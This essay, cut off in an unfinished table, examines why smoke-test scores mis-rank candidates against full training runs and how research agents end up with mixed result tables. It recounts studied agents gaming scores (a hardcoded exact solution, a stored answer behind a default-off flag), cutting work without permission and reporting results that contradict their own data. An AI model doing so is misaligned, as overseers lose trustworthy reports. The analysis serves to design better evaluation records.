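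The loss curves of different optimizers could cross several times while the learning rate was decaying. Xu suggests that this happens because an optimizer that tolerates a high rate can lead while the rate is constant, but one that adapts to the variance of its gradients gains more from the late decay. Wen and colleagues also found that changing one setting, such as weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, could produce fast early improvement and then a plateau. They recommend comparing only final checkpoints.

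Rankings also changed with run length among completed runs. The optimizer Muon was best at one to four times the Chinchilla amount of training data, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. In a further test at sixteen times, Soap beat Muon on models of 130 million and 300 million parameters. The learning-rate schedule can't explain this reversal, because every run had finished its decay. For models of up to 520 million parameters, the team had also tuned the important settings for each length.

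Model size also changed the comparison. AdamW needed 1.4 times as much data as the best optimizers to reach the same loss at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. Extrapolating from 16 runs, the team predicts that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters, a size it did not test.

Short runs did better at choosing settings within a single method. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that, for most optimizers, the best learning rate at 2.1 billion tokens was still the best at 16.8 billion. Wen and colleagues had a harder task because their best learning rates shifted as model size and data both varied. They fitted a formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict AdamW's settings at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full search.

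The two studies disagree about whether Muon beats another optimizer, Mars. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size, the amount of text used for each weight update. Their batches held at least 0.4 million tokens, while the most heavily tuned experiments in the other study used 0.1 million or fewer. So a smoke test that shrinks the batch to fit a smaller GPU may change which optimizer wins, even if it doesn't shorten training.

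### What hyperparameter search found first

Researchers encountered this problem in hyperparameter search, where many methods drop weak configurations after a few epochs to save compute. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers.

Wistuba and colleagues measured how often early judgments of a configuration would have been wrong. They used stored training runs from LCBench, which covers 2,000 networks on each of 35 datasets, and NAS-Bench-201, which covers 15,625 network designs. At each budget, they took the configurations in the top third and counted how many had ranked below the top third at some smaller budget. The share reached 40% on LCBench and 80% on NAS-Bench-201.

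These numbers make any single smoke test look riskier than it is. They include every configuration that was outside the top third at even one earlier epoch, perhaps by one place. If rankings at different epochs were unrelated, two thirds of the top group would have been outside the top third at any given earlier epoch, and nearly all of them at some point. Short runs can therefore carry useful information even when the figure is 80%. Still, a loop that permanently discarded everything outside the top third at every epoch would lose many good candidates.

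In *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2023), Egelé, Guyon and colleagues found that a very crude smoke test worked well. They trained 200 configurations for one epoch each, then trained the best three for 100 epochs and picked the winner. This took 500 epochs, against 20,000 for training all 200 in full, and the final error was similar. A standard method that prunes candidates in stages used about four times as many epochs as the crude one, with no clear gain.

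Egelé and colleagues plotted 1,000 learning curves to see why their one-epoch method worked. The good and bad models had already separated after one epoch, and the order among the good ones settled after about five. They got similar results on four benchmarks, including LCBench, where Wistuba and colleagues had found their 40%. Both results can hold because the one-epoch method can succeed without ranking the models correctly, as long as one of its three finalists is strong. Full runs then identify the best finalist. Egelé and colleagues also suspected that the benchmarks were too easy, and called for harder ones on which their method would fail.

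### Later measurements

Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, studied runs shortened by using less data, covering 28 learning methods on 265 datasets. They call a learning curve ill-behaved if more data makes the model significantly worse at some point, or if the gains don't steadily diminish. About 14% of the curves were ill-behaved, almost twice the earlier estimate.

The problem was rare for decision trees (1.5%) and gradient boosting, which combines many trees (1.9%), but common for small neural networks (28%) and one kind of support vector machine (58%). Linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, tends to have its highest error when the number of training examples roughly equals the number of input features, so a smoke test with 200 examples and 200 features would measure it near its worst.

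Well-behaved curves can cross too, as A and B did above, so Yan and colleagues tested crossings separately. They ran successive halving, which repeatedly drops the weakest candidates and gives the rest more data, on one group of five methods whose curves rarely cross and another whose curves often do. It nearly always found the best method or the runner-up in the first group, but did so less often in the second. Fitting a curve to the early scores and projecting it forward doesn't reliably solve the problem. Fitting errors were more than ten times larger on curves that got worse at some point than on those that didn't.

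Carstensen, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Frozen Layers*, tracked how agreement with the full run grows during training. They trained a small language model of 14 million parameters under many combinations of settings and compared rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*D*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *D* is the number of places a candidate moves between two rankings of *n* candidates without ties. Like Kendall's tau, ρ ranges from −1 to 1, but it gives extra weight to large moves. For models A, B and C above, the 1,000-step and full-run rankings have a ρ of 0.5.

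| Share of training tokens seen | ρ with the full run | Pairs in the wrong order (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.44 | 35% |
| 19% | 0.84 | 18% |
| 29% | 0.87 | 16% |
| 50% | 0.89 | 14% |
| 80% | 0.93 | 11% |

The last column is a conversion that assumes normally distributed scores. Reading scores at 20% of training instead of 10% improved the prediction of the full-run order far more than going from 20% to 80% did. The schedule probably explains part of the disagreement that remained at 80%. The scores were read mid-run, and the settings under test included the length of the cooldown, which ranged from the last tenth to the last half of the run. At 80%, some runs were well into their cooldown and others hadn't started it.

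In the same experiment, Carstensen and colleagues tried a different kind of smoke test. They froze the network's early layers at their random starting values and trained only the later ones, for the full number of steps. When they trained about 40% of the layers, the ranking of settings had a correlation near 1 with the ranking for the whole network. These runs reached the end of their schedules, which may be one reason the rankings matched so closely. The result comes from comparing training settings on a tiny language model and a small image classifier, so it may not carry over to comparisons of architectures.

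### Stopping an agent's test early

A leaderboard of agents can save compute by cutting short test runs rather than training runs. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained two classifiers on records of past agents, one to predict success and the other failure. The system stops a new agent's run when either classifier is confident enough, then records the predicted outcome. They tested it by predicting each agent's results with classifiers trained only on other agents' records.

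| Benchmark | Agents | ρ with the full ranking | Agents keeping their exact rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 0.991 | 81% |
| TerminalBench, model absent from training | 37 | 0.959 | 59% |
| TerminalBench, agent software absent from training | 37 | 0.994 | 70% |
| Toolathlon | 22 | 0.994 | 70% |

These are the highest correlations in this literature, but they don't describe raw short-run scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the system halted about 35% of runs and let the others finish. This saved 26% of the steps and moved each agent's score by 1.1 percentage points on average. A more aggressive threshold saved 63% of the steps but moved scores by an average of 4.1 points.

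A fixed cutoff would be much cruder than the classifiers. In one 45-step run that Shi and colleagues describe, the agent spent 20 steps reproducing a bug, made its only change to the source code at step 23 and then kept testing. A cutoff at step 20 would have scored the task as a failure, while the classifiers could make their prediction later, with better evidence.

The top ranks can also change even when the correlation is high. In both TerminalBench tests, including the one with a ρ of 0.994, one of the top three agents moved two places and another moved one.

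### Research agents ranked by the clock

The curves of research agents also cross. They plot the score of the best solution an agent has found so far against the time it has spent on the problem.

AutoResearchExam, a 24-hour benchmark from Bespoke Labs, has 29 tasks and scores solutions on hidden tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had better solutions than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for about the first three hours, and then Fable overtook it. But the leaderboard ranks agents by their average score over the time elapsed so far, which rewards early progress. On that measure, Fable had a narrow lead by hour 22. A 12-hour benchmark could therefore have ranked either model first, depending on whether it scored the current solution or used the average. Many agents were also still improving at hour 12. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, for example, found a better solution after that point in 79% of its runs.

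Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) shows a reversal between two named models. Agents had to modify a training script to get a small language model to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. A record counted only if the average loss of eight training runs on fixed seeds beat a slightly stricter threshold, so the scores were fairly reliable. The agents' time budget varied.

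| Agent | Best after 24 hours | Final record | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 days |

Sol Pro led by 80 steps after a day, but Opus finished 40 steps ahead. Sol Pro made 82% of its total improvement in the first 24 hours, compared with 40% for Opus. Opus had slightly less time, so its win wasn't due to a longer run.

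Chance might explain why the two runs changed places. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps at the 24-hour mark. If that is the average difference and such differences follow a normal curve, two runs of one model would be at least 80 steps apart about one time in four. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising, so each row of the table shows one selected run. The table is therefore weak evidence that the two models would change places again.

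Seventeen entries have both a 24-hour and a final figure. Of their 136 pairs, 16 are in opposite orders in the two columns, and three more are tied in one column. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 are the top two in both. Opus 4.8 rises from tenth to fifth, and Sol Pro drops from third to seventh. But the final runs lasted from 1.1 to 8.7 days, so the final column mixes budgets. Fable and Opus 5 still lead in a separate Prime Intellect comparison at equal budgets.

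### When the longer test changes more than the length

A short-run lead can disappear in a longer run for reasons other than the two score curves crossing. In a series of automated experiments on computer players for a board game, a modified player beat the existing one by 0.47 points in a short screen with three seeds and a search budget of 100. It lost by 0.69 points in a deeper test with six seeds and a budget of 200. The second test also used different seeds and a different horizon, so we can't tell which difference caused the reversal.

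Another idea from the same campaign suggests that a three-seed lead may mean little. It led by 0.84 points on three seeds, with a 95% interval from −5.17 to +6.84, but trailed by 0.35 on 12 new seeds, with an interval from −1.10 to +0.39. Both intervals include zero, so noise could explain the reversal without any crossing.

Rerunning the short test on the new seeds would separate the two explanations. If the candidate still leads, its advantage probably depends on the length of the test. If the lead disappears, it was probably due to chance in the first screen.

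### When a short run is a safe guide

Short runs are most reliable for ruling out bad candidates, as with model C and the one-epoch experiment. They are also fairly good for choosing among settings of one method. They are least reliable for comparing methods that perform similarly but learn in different ways, such as two optimizers, or a regularized network and an unregularized one.

Each short run should complete a schedule planned for its own length, with the same batch size as the full run if possible. Candidates should share seeds. Several agents in Prime Intellect's experiment found that repeating a recipe on the same seed changed the loss much less than switching seeds did, which let them detect smaller differences with the same compute. Sharing seeds reduces noise, but the full-run order can still differ if the candidates' loss curves cross after the short run ends.

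The best evidence for a particular loop comes from running a varied set of its candidates at both lengths. For each one, subtract the short score from the full score, and let *s* be the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences are roughly normal and unrelated to the short scores, a smoke-test lead between two candidates chosen in advance should exceed about 2.3*s* before anyone is 95% confident that the full run will agree. (The factor is 1.64 × √2, because both candidates' differences vary.)

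In the opening example, the losses of A, B and C change by −1.00, −0.50 and −1.00 between 1,000 steps and the full run, so *s* is 0.29 and the required lead is 0.67. B's lead of 0.90 over C is large enough, and B still beats C in the full run. B's lead of 0.40 over A is too small, and A beats B in the full run. A real calibration needs far more than three candidates, and it covers only the kinds of change it included. A loop that calibrates on learning rates and later starts trying new optimizers needs new full runs to recalibrate.

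## How research agents come to produce mixed tables

A research agent can produce a mixed leaderboard through ordinary steps. Suppose it tries a new normalization step in an optimizer. The first run crashes, so the agent cuts training from 3,000 steps to 100 while it repairs the code. The repaired script reports a loss of 5.90 and adds it to the usual results file, where the full runs all have losses near 3.30. The agent writes in its working notes that this was "only 100 steps", but the remark is lost when the harness condenses the notes some hours later. When the agent next chooses what to build on, it sorts the file, finds 5.90 at the bottom and rejects normalization. If it had cut the test data instead of the training, the run might have ranked first and become the new baseline.

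Human teams also produce mixed tables, and at some of these steps they are no less prone to error than agents. Several studies from 2026 document individual steps of this process in real runs, but none was designed to measure how often smoke tests and full runs end up in one ranking.

### The agent shortens a run

Shortening a run to debug it is good practice, and human engineers do it as much as agents do. Unplanned short runs are more of a problem. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by the coding agents Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic, on the fewest-steps contest that Prime Intellect repeated with more models in August. The agents made about 10,000 runs, and Codex sometimes killed a run before the learning rate had finished decaying.

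A run killed before the cooldown makes its recipe look worse than it is. It is also hard to spot later, because it began as a full run and has a full run's name and settings. Human researchers also kill runs that look hopeless, sometimes wrongly, but they launch far fewer. Ten thousand runs in two weeks is one every two minutes, and nobody inspects that many loss curves.

Agents also plan experiments that are too small. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to rediscover published findings about language models and classified the agents' mistakes. One type, "laziness", is testing only a handful of samples instead of running the full experiment. Laziness is probably not the main problem, since the paper traces most errors to research planning and conclusions. Most of the experiments date from August 2025 and used models that are now well behind the best.

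One agent in that study had a good reason to run a small test. It was investigating whether language models improve when they correct their own answers, and the task allowed 300 calls per model. Its main run used 30 questions from each of three datasets over three rounds, which took 270 calls. Using 50 questions per dataset, as its earlier pilot had, would have taken 450. The "main run" was therefore smaller than the "pilot", and anyone who used those labels to decide which result to trust would have chosen the wrong one. The agent disclosed both sample sizes and the reason for the difference.

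In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report how often three agents wrote underpowered papers. Each agent wrote 39 computer science papers, which the researchers compared with the code and results behind them. They counted a paper as underpowered if, for example, it used a single seed or one small dataset where the question called for several, or if it was presented as a pilot.

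| Agent | Underpowered | Departed from its experiment plan | Disagreed with its own code or results | Experiments planned per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 25.6% | 17.9% | 31% | 10.6 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 41.0% | 20.5% | 5% | 5.7 |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 82.1% | 33.3% | 77% | 13.2 |

Kimi Code planned the most experiments but spent the least time on each paper, 4.1 hours compared with 13.0 for Claude Code. When a plan needs more time than the agent will spend, the agent ends up scaling it down. When Zhang and colleagues reran the GPU topics on newer chips, the average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. This suggests that the limit was the agent's choice of experiments rather than the hardware, although they tested only Codex.

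In a human research group, someone other than the experimenter usually knows the plan, so a student who ran one seed instead of five can expect to be asked about it at the next meeting. When an agent works overnight, there is often nobody to ask it about such a change.

### The score goes into the usual file

A script writes smoke-test and full-run results to the same place. An engineer debugging by hand can read a score off the screen without recording it. The agent in a loop like autoresearch has instructions to log its experiments, so its debugging runs are likely to get rows too. Human teams have the same problem once they use a tracking service that logs every run automatically.

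The usual file may have no place for the facts that distinguish the runs, so agents tend to put them in file names. In the May experiment, Prime Intellect asked Claude to review the agents' work, and Claude wrongly concluded that Codex had never repeated a result on several seeds during one phase. Codex's file names ended in `_seed1234` or `_seed2`, but Claude had looked for `_s1`, `_s2` and `_s3`. Claude corrected itself only after the humans objected.

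Even a step-count column can be ambiguous. In the last round of the May runs, the agents used learning-rate schedules that continued after the model reached the target loss. One schedule was 3,050 steps long, and the model reached the target at step 2,920. A column headed "steps" could hold either number, although a run planned for 2,920 steps would have followed a different schedule.

### A parser takes the last number

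A training log can run to thousands of lines, so an agent usually writes a parser, a piece of code that picks the score out of the program's output. During the August experiment, Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 wrote one called `run_probe`, which Prime Intellect published. It works like this:

1. It takes a clean copy of the training script and applies the agent's edits, after checking that each piece of text it is about to replace occurs exactly once.
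2. If the agent has asked for a particular number of steps, the function puts that number in place of the usual 3,080.
3. It runs the script and saves the output under the probe's name.
4. It restores the clean script.
5. It searches the output for lines that contain a step, a total number of steps and a validation loss. It keeps only lines where the step equals the total, and returns the last loss among them, or nothing if there are none.

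The check in the last step catches killed runs. If training stops at step 2,000 of 3,080, no line has matching numbers and the function returns nothing. But a run that the agent shortened to 500 steps ends at step 500 of 500, which passes. The agent gets back only a number, with no record of how long the model trained. The saved output still contains the number of steps, but the training script no longer does.

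The code also allows the opposite mistake, where the agent believes a run is short but it is a full one. It checks every edit except the change to the number of steps, so if the clean script set that number to anything other than 3,080, the replacement would do nothing.

Prime Intellect does not report that Kimi K3 ever confused a short probe with a full run, and a probe could not become an official record, which required eight training runs. But the example shows how easily an ordinary, fairly careful parser can drop the number of steps, which a ranking needs. Another function in the same collection is safer, though perhaps only by accident, because it matches only lines with a total of exactly 3,000 steps and returns an empty list for a run of any other length. In a third example, the agent had its training script print all of a run's settings, including the number of steps, at the start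 of the log.

Parsing failures can also shrink a test unintentionally. In Wang and colleagues' FIRE-Bench study, one agent sent a language model 500 prompts about medical patients to see whether the predicted costs depended on race. Its parser could read only 182 of the replies, so the results covered 36% of the intended sample. The agent reported this, but a table that listed the number of prompts would have shown 500.

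Human engineers often write parsers like these with the same omissions, so a human team is about as likely to produce a mixed table. But people also tend to plot the loss curve, and a curve that ends at step 500 is hard to miss.

### The note gets lost

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, many harnesses replace the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. A summary of several hundred experiments will probably keep the scores and drop most of the remarks. A remark such as "only 100 steps" is easy to drop because it seems unimportant while the information is still in the agent's context.

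Prime Intellect prepared for this in May by having the agents keep a log file from which a fresh session could pick up the work. Codex read and updated its files constantly and kept working through compactions. But agents don't always act on what is written down. The agents had instructions from the beginning to keep improving on each new record, not just to beat 3,500 steps, but they missed this until a human explained it explicitly.

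Information can also get lost between agents. Prime Intellect used a separate Claude agent to monitor the progress of two competitors, Claude Code and Codex. The monitor listed Claude Code at 2,950 steps and Codex at 3,027, omitting a valid Codex run at 2,949 that Codex had not committed to Git. Nobody had told the monitor to count only committed runs, and it reported uncommitted ones elsewhere in the same answer. The table therefore showed Claude Code 77 steps ahead when the best results put Codex ahead by one.

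That one-step difference means nothing, especially as one result rested on 31 training runs and the other on eight. The 77 steps would have mattered to anyone deciding which agent's approach to pursue. The monitor had applied different rules to different rows, which did similar damage to what mixing smoke tests with full runs would do. Prime Intellect suspects that Claude tends to favor its own work, but it calls this part of its account mostly impressions, and a few examples can't show whether the cause was favoritism or carelessness.

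Pilot results can turn into general claims in the same way. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes SIBYL, which divides research among agents with roles such as planner, experimenter, critic and writer. In one project, on image augmentation, SIBYL trained a small network for 10 epochs and got a promising result. The system had held back any broader claim because the larger experiments were missing. Yet the latest draft of the project's paper made claims about 200-epoch training, giving readers no reason to doubt that the long runs existed. The version that went to review still described a 10-epoch pilot with one seed.

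In another SIBYL project, a draft reported that certain methods for speeding up language models multiply each other's gains, based on two seeds and 200 of the benchmark's 1,319 problems. Later experiments found that some of the methods interfere with each other, and the system dropped the claim. The draft had other problems besides the small sample. One of the methods turned out to do almost nothing, and several of the statistics had no support in the data.

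SIBYL's agents often wrote down the right lesson without changing what they did next. In a third project, they recommended a script to compare the paper's numbers with the raw results, but the system didn't require it until they had recommended it nine times. By then, a draft reported 12.3% where the raw data gave 0.0%. When the check ran, the paper's headline ratio fell from 4.1 to 2.7. A label stored in the files themselves worked better. In another project, the later summaries of an unfinished experiment were still marked "pilot".

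Wang and colleagues built SIBYL and picked these cases by hand from its records, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often pilot results turn into claims. But the cases show that storing a fact in the project is not enough if the agent that writes the table or the paper never receives it.

Human teams are less likely to go wrong at this step while the person who ran the smoke test is still around, because that person remembers the shortcut or at least recognizes the odd number when a colleague mentions it. A new employee who inherits a former colleague's spreadsheet is in much the same position as an agent after compaction. However, people change jobs every few years, while an agent may go through several compactions in a night.

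### The next choice goes to the best score

Most loops build on the candidate with the best score, so one misleading row can affect everything that follows. A person reading the table may ask where a surprising score came from, although people are less inclined to ask when the score supports their own idea. An agent that sorts the file and takes the top row can choose a candidate without examining its score.

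Good ideas that a loop has wrongly discarded are harder to find than false winners, which stay visible because later experiments build on them. Prime Intellect thinks that in May the agents dropped some promising methods too early, and that they did not always adjust basic settings such as the learning rate before judging a new optimizer. One example was Soap, the optimizer that overtook Muon in long runs in the comparison by Wen and colleagues. The agents gave up on it in their first round, but by the last round a version of Soap was part of both agents' best recipes. Those recipes had changed a great deal in the meantime, so the early verdict may have been right for the early recipe, but it was a poor basis for dismissing the method.

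In August, xAI's Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful normalization method because of bugs in its own code. A human team can make the same mistake, but a researcher who has read about a method working elsewhere may suspect the code before the idea. Prime Intellect found that weaker models tended to treat their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad.

Before picking a winner, a careful agent might check that all the full runs have finished, because a candidate missing its full run may have only a smoke-test score. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a failure of such a check in *Into the Unknown*. They gave nine agents 15 open research problems, each with a direction proposed by a scientist who had worked on the original study. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two values of a setting, but its launch program included them at only one. The agent then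 wrote a checker that took its list of expected runs from the launch program, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs had never started.

The count of 41 was correct for the runs the agent had scheduled, but the checker would have needed the original plan to find the missing four. Lee and colleagues restarted agents up to five times to review their own work, which gave Claude chances to notice the omission, but it kept relying on the checker. A human team that builds its progress page from the job queue can miss unscheduled runs in the same way, unless someone who knows the plan checks the table for missing runs.

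Lee and colleagues reviewed the records of 64 submissions by hand and found that in 58 of them the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. In 21, the agent had cut back the required work without permission, for instance by running fewer experiments, even though it had no time limit. Both categories cover much more than ranking short runs against full ones, so neither count measures how many agents did that.

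### Honest error, cut corners and gaming

The same wrong row can come from an honest error, a cut corner or an attempt to game the score. In an honest error, the agent doesn't realize that two scores aren't comparable. An agent that cuts a corner knows that the proper run or check is missing but goes ahead anyway. An agent that games the score gets it without doing the work behind it. The cause affects the fix, because better records can prevent many honest errors but won't stop an agent that ignores them. A gamed score is worthless even if it is well documented.

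The 41-of-41 checker looks like an honest error, since nothing in Lee and colleagues' description suggests that the agent knew about the missing runs. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two fifths of Codex's papers were underpowered, but Codex was often honest about this and called them pilots or feasibility studies, so someone building a leaderboard could leave those results out. Kimi Code's papers would be much harder to handle, because 77% did not match the code or results behind them, compared with only 5% of Codex's.

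The widest survey of these problems is *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), by Fei, Liu and colleagues. They ran eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks, which gave 800 records, and had an AI judge check the records for 45 kinds of failure. In the most common failure, found in 82.5% of the records, the agent noticed a serious flaw in its own work but reported the conclusion unchanged.

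In one of these cases, an agent compared a simple model for predicting the energy use of buildings with a neural network and found that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the network's training had failed. Its R² was 0.076, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. In its own review, the agent called the main finding "uninterpretable" for this reason. It could have fixed the problem by retraining the network, but it left the 22.4% in the abstract. Fei and colleagues do not consider the agent dishonest, since anyone who read the review could see the flaw. The agent still took a shortcut, and a leaderboard, which has no review section, would have shown only the 22.4%.

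The 82.5% figure needs some caution because Fei and colleagues place this failure in a group whose labels they consider less reliable, although the judge agreed fairly well with human experts overall. Their limits on time and text may also have discouraged agents from going back to fix things. A flaw left in place can be anything from a weak baseline to a missing control.

Two of their other cases are examples of gaming. In one task, the agent had to write a program that learns to solve differential equations from examples. For one equation, it found the exact solution in the task's description and submitted it as a formula, without looking at the training data. In the other task, the agent had to search for a good way to protect a quantum computer against errors. Its program contained a real search but ran it only if someone turned on a particular setting. By default, the program returned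 a stored answer, and the evaluation never changed that setting.

That setting looks a lot like the switch an engineer might add for a quick debugging run. The stored answer probably came from a real search in an earlier session, and the agent's code comments described the setup openly. An agent could produce nearly the same file by adding a shortcut for testing and forgetting to remove it, so the code alone shows that the score is invalid, but not always why.

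### What the logs can show

Logs are most useful for showing what an agent knew when it ranked two scores. In the example at the start of this section, the note "only 100 steps" comes first, then the compaction, then the ranking. If the summary no longer contained the note, the agent probably made an honest error. If the note was still in its context, the agent either overlooked it or ignored it to save work, and its reasoning at that point may show which. An agent that kept the note but removed it from the final table is harder to excuse.

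The order of events also helps explain why a run was short. An agent that settles on a 30-item test before it sees any scores is probably saving money, while one that stops at item 30 because the score is high at that point is choosing the result. Honest confusion between short and full runs should sometimes hurt the agent's favorite candidate, so a long series of errors that all help that candidate calls for a closer look.

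The final report is a poor place to look for any of this. According to Fei and colleagues, most of the evidence against a faulty claim is already in the agent's own project folder, but the agent never compares the claim with that evidence. Their judge, which could open the code, data and logs, found 81% of the failures that human experts had marked. A simpler judge that read only the transcript found 64%, though some of the difference may come from the first judge's better instructions.

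In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a separate training log for each seed. Lee and colleagues also found that 85 submissions reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Those counts don't show how many agents knew their claims were false. Even a complete log may not show this, because an agent's written reasoning may leave out part of what led to its choice.

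### Agents that screen first and confirm later

Some agents already handle short tests well. Prime Intellect's August experiment covered 18 models, and the strongest treated a single-seed result as a reason to look further. They repeated borderline results on three seeds, and ran eight only when they judged the improvement likely to be real. One agent asked its helpers to design "1-run screens followed by 8-run confirmation". The weaker models often dropped a whole family of ideas after one seed.

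Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise in the scores. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. The strongest agents also retested ideas that had failed earlier. Claude Opus 5 set a new record by returning to an optimizer setting after other parts of the recipe had changed, and a late retest by Claude Fable 5 saved 31 steps. Retesting can recover a good idea that a misleading row pushed down the table.

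*Into the Unknown* also found large differences between models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed every integrity check on 11 of its 15 submissions, while six of the nine agents had no submission that passed them all. GPT-6 Astra was also the automated judge, which may have helped its score. Fei and colleagues are less optimistic about better models. They found much the same failures in all eight of their combinations, although the strongest models invented fewer results.

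A model that performs well in one setting can be careless in another. Claude Fable 5 won Prime Intellect's August contest by a wide margin, but it also wrote the checker that missed four runs, and none of its 15 submissions to *Into the Unknown* passed all the integrity checks. The tasks were very different, which may account for much of the contrast. But in the contest, a script that the agent could not edit determined what counted as a record, whereas for the checker that missed four runs, Claude took the list of required runs from its own launching program.

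## What to record with each score, and which scores may be compared

If the harness had stored the remark "only 100 steps" in a column next to the score, it would not have been lost when the agent's context was compacted. A run record is the stored facts about how a run produced its score. Some fields in this record must match before two scores can be ranked against each other, and those fields form the comparability key. The harness should write the record, because an agent that writes its own can leave out the same things it leaves out of its notes.

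### The run record, field by field

Here are invented records for two runs of the normalization idea from the previous section. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents and changes whenever they change.

| Field | Full run | Smoke test | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | full | smoke | Key |
| Steps planned | 3,000 | 100 | Key |
| Steps completed | 3,000 | 100 | Check |
| Training data | hash `a41c`, 2 billion tokens | hash `7be0`, 100 million tokens | Key |
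| Test items scored | hash `c93d`, 10,000 of 10,000 | hash `1f28`, 500 of 10,000 | Key |
| Seeds | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | Key |
| Learning-rate schedule | cosine over 3,000 steps | cosine over 100 steps | Key if the protocol fixes it |
| Grader and harness version | 2.1 | 2.1 | Key |
| Hardware | 8 × H200 | 8 × H200 | Key if the budget is in minutes |
| Starting state | hash `90d2` | hash `90d2` | Check |
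| Candidate's code | commit `5d1f` | commit `5d1f` | Information |
| Exit status | finished | finished | Check |

Both runs completed every step they planned and exited normally, so a table with only a status column would show no difference between them.

The harness should store each run's purpose before the run starts, so that an agent can't later relabel a lucky smoke test as a full run. It should also store numbers such as the question count beside that label, because one agent in the FIRE-Bench study used fewer questions in its "main run" than in its "pilot".

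The test-item hash should cover only the items the run scored, because a hash of the whole test file stays the same whether a run scores all of it or the first 500 items. Each score's record should give both the number of items scored and the size of the full test. For example, a Hugging Face results file for Llama-3.2-3B lists 164 original items and 164 effective ones for a coding test. The example in NVIDIA's *result format* gives 12,000 samples and a confidence interval but no total, so a reader has to know the size of the benchmark to tell whether the run was complete.

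The grader version matters because the code that extracts a score can change the result even when the model stays the same. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) describes a harness that scores one task by AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). If a log contains both an AUC and a value labeled `val_bpb`, the parser ignores the AUC and reports one minus `val_bpb`. Anyone who changed that rule would need to separate the rows scored before the change from those scored after it. Regrading saved outputs often takes much less compute than repeating the runs, which is a good reason to keep the outputs.

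Hardware belongs in the key when every run gets the same number of minutes, as in autoresearch. When every run gets the same number of steps, hardware mostly affects speed, so the field is recorded only for information. Clock time can be unreliable even on one machine. Overgrid, which published the board-game campaign mentioned earlier, found that jumps in the host's clock made unrelated processes appear to stall together. It now also counts the candidate moves each player examines, and doesn't use average clock times to decide which player to adopt.

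Exit status needs more than two values. Overgrid records whether a game ended naturally, was decided by a tie-breaking rule, hit a length cap or failed, so a capped game can't count as a win.

Recording the starting state with each score shows whether two experiments began from the same place. Wong tested whether agents repeat fewer bad ideas when they can see a summary of past trials, and fewer still when the summary includes reasons. Only one of three small replicates showed the expected order. But hashes of the training script showed that nobody had reset it between the arms of that replicate, so the agent that saw reasons started from the previous agent's best script. That replicate was therefore not a fair test of the hypothesis.

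### Settings requested and settings in effect

A harness that copies settings from the agent's saved code can store the wrong values. In the O'Reilly account, a record built from Git would have listed a learning rate of 0.5 for every experiment that the linter had switched to 0.3. The engineer read the logs only because experiments 30 to 38 had produced nothing worth keeping, and now plans to add a three-line check of the file before every run. Such a check could compare the file's hash at launch with that of the version the agent saved.

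Other agents can also change a file. In one of Prime Intellect's August runs, an agent noticed that its code had changed unexpectedly and suspected the helper agents that shared its working directory. It later told its helpers only to analyze, not to edit files or launch runs.

One early run in Overgrid requested a search budget of 60, but the program accepted nothing below 100 and used its default of 800 instead. It played 864 games at more than 13 times the requested budget, a mistake that a file check would not have caught. Overgrid excluded those games from every estimate of playing strength, and its configuration generator now rejects such requests before scheduling a match.

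The number of candidates examined per game might have revealed the mistake. It was about 16,200 in the 864 games, compared with about 7,000 across the campaign's 7,776 valid games, although the games may have differed in other ways too.

Wong's harness had a similar problem with a task that trains a network to find faint signals in detector recordings. In fast mode, the program took the training set size, recording length, batch size and number of epochs from its environment, which overrode the values in `train.py`. Agents kept proposing changes to those values in the file, but the changes had no effect. A hash of the file would have confirmed that it contained the agent's edit, but not which values the program used.

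The safest place to collect the settings is inside the running program, after it has read its arguments and environment and filled in any defaults. The record should hold both the requested settings and those in effect. If they differ, the harness should keep the row out of the ranking until someone explains why. The 864 games may have been a fair test at a budget of 800, but listing a run under settings that nobody chose is safe only if the record contains all its other settings.

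### Why a completeness check needs three numbers

Kimi K3's `run_probe` function compares the steps done with the steps planned, so it catches killed runs but passes shortened ones. Comparing the steps done with the number the protocol requires would catch both, but would miss a longer run that someone stopped at exactly the required step.

| Run | Done | Planned | Demanded | Done = planned | Done = demanded | Planned = demanded |
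|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
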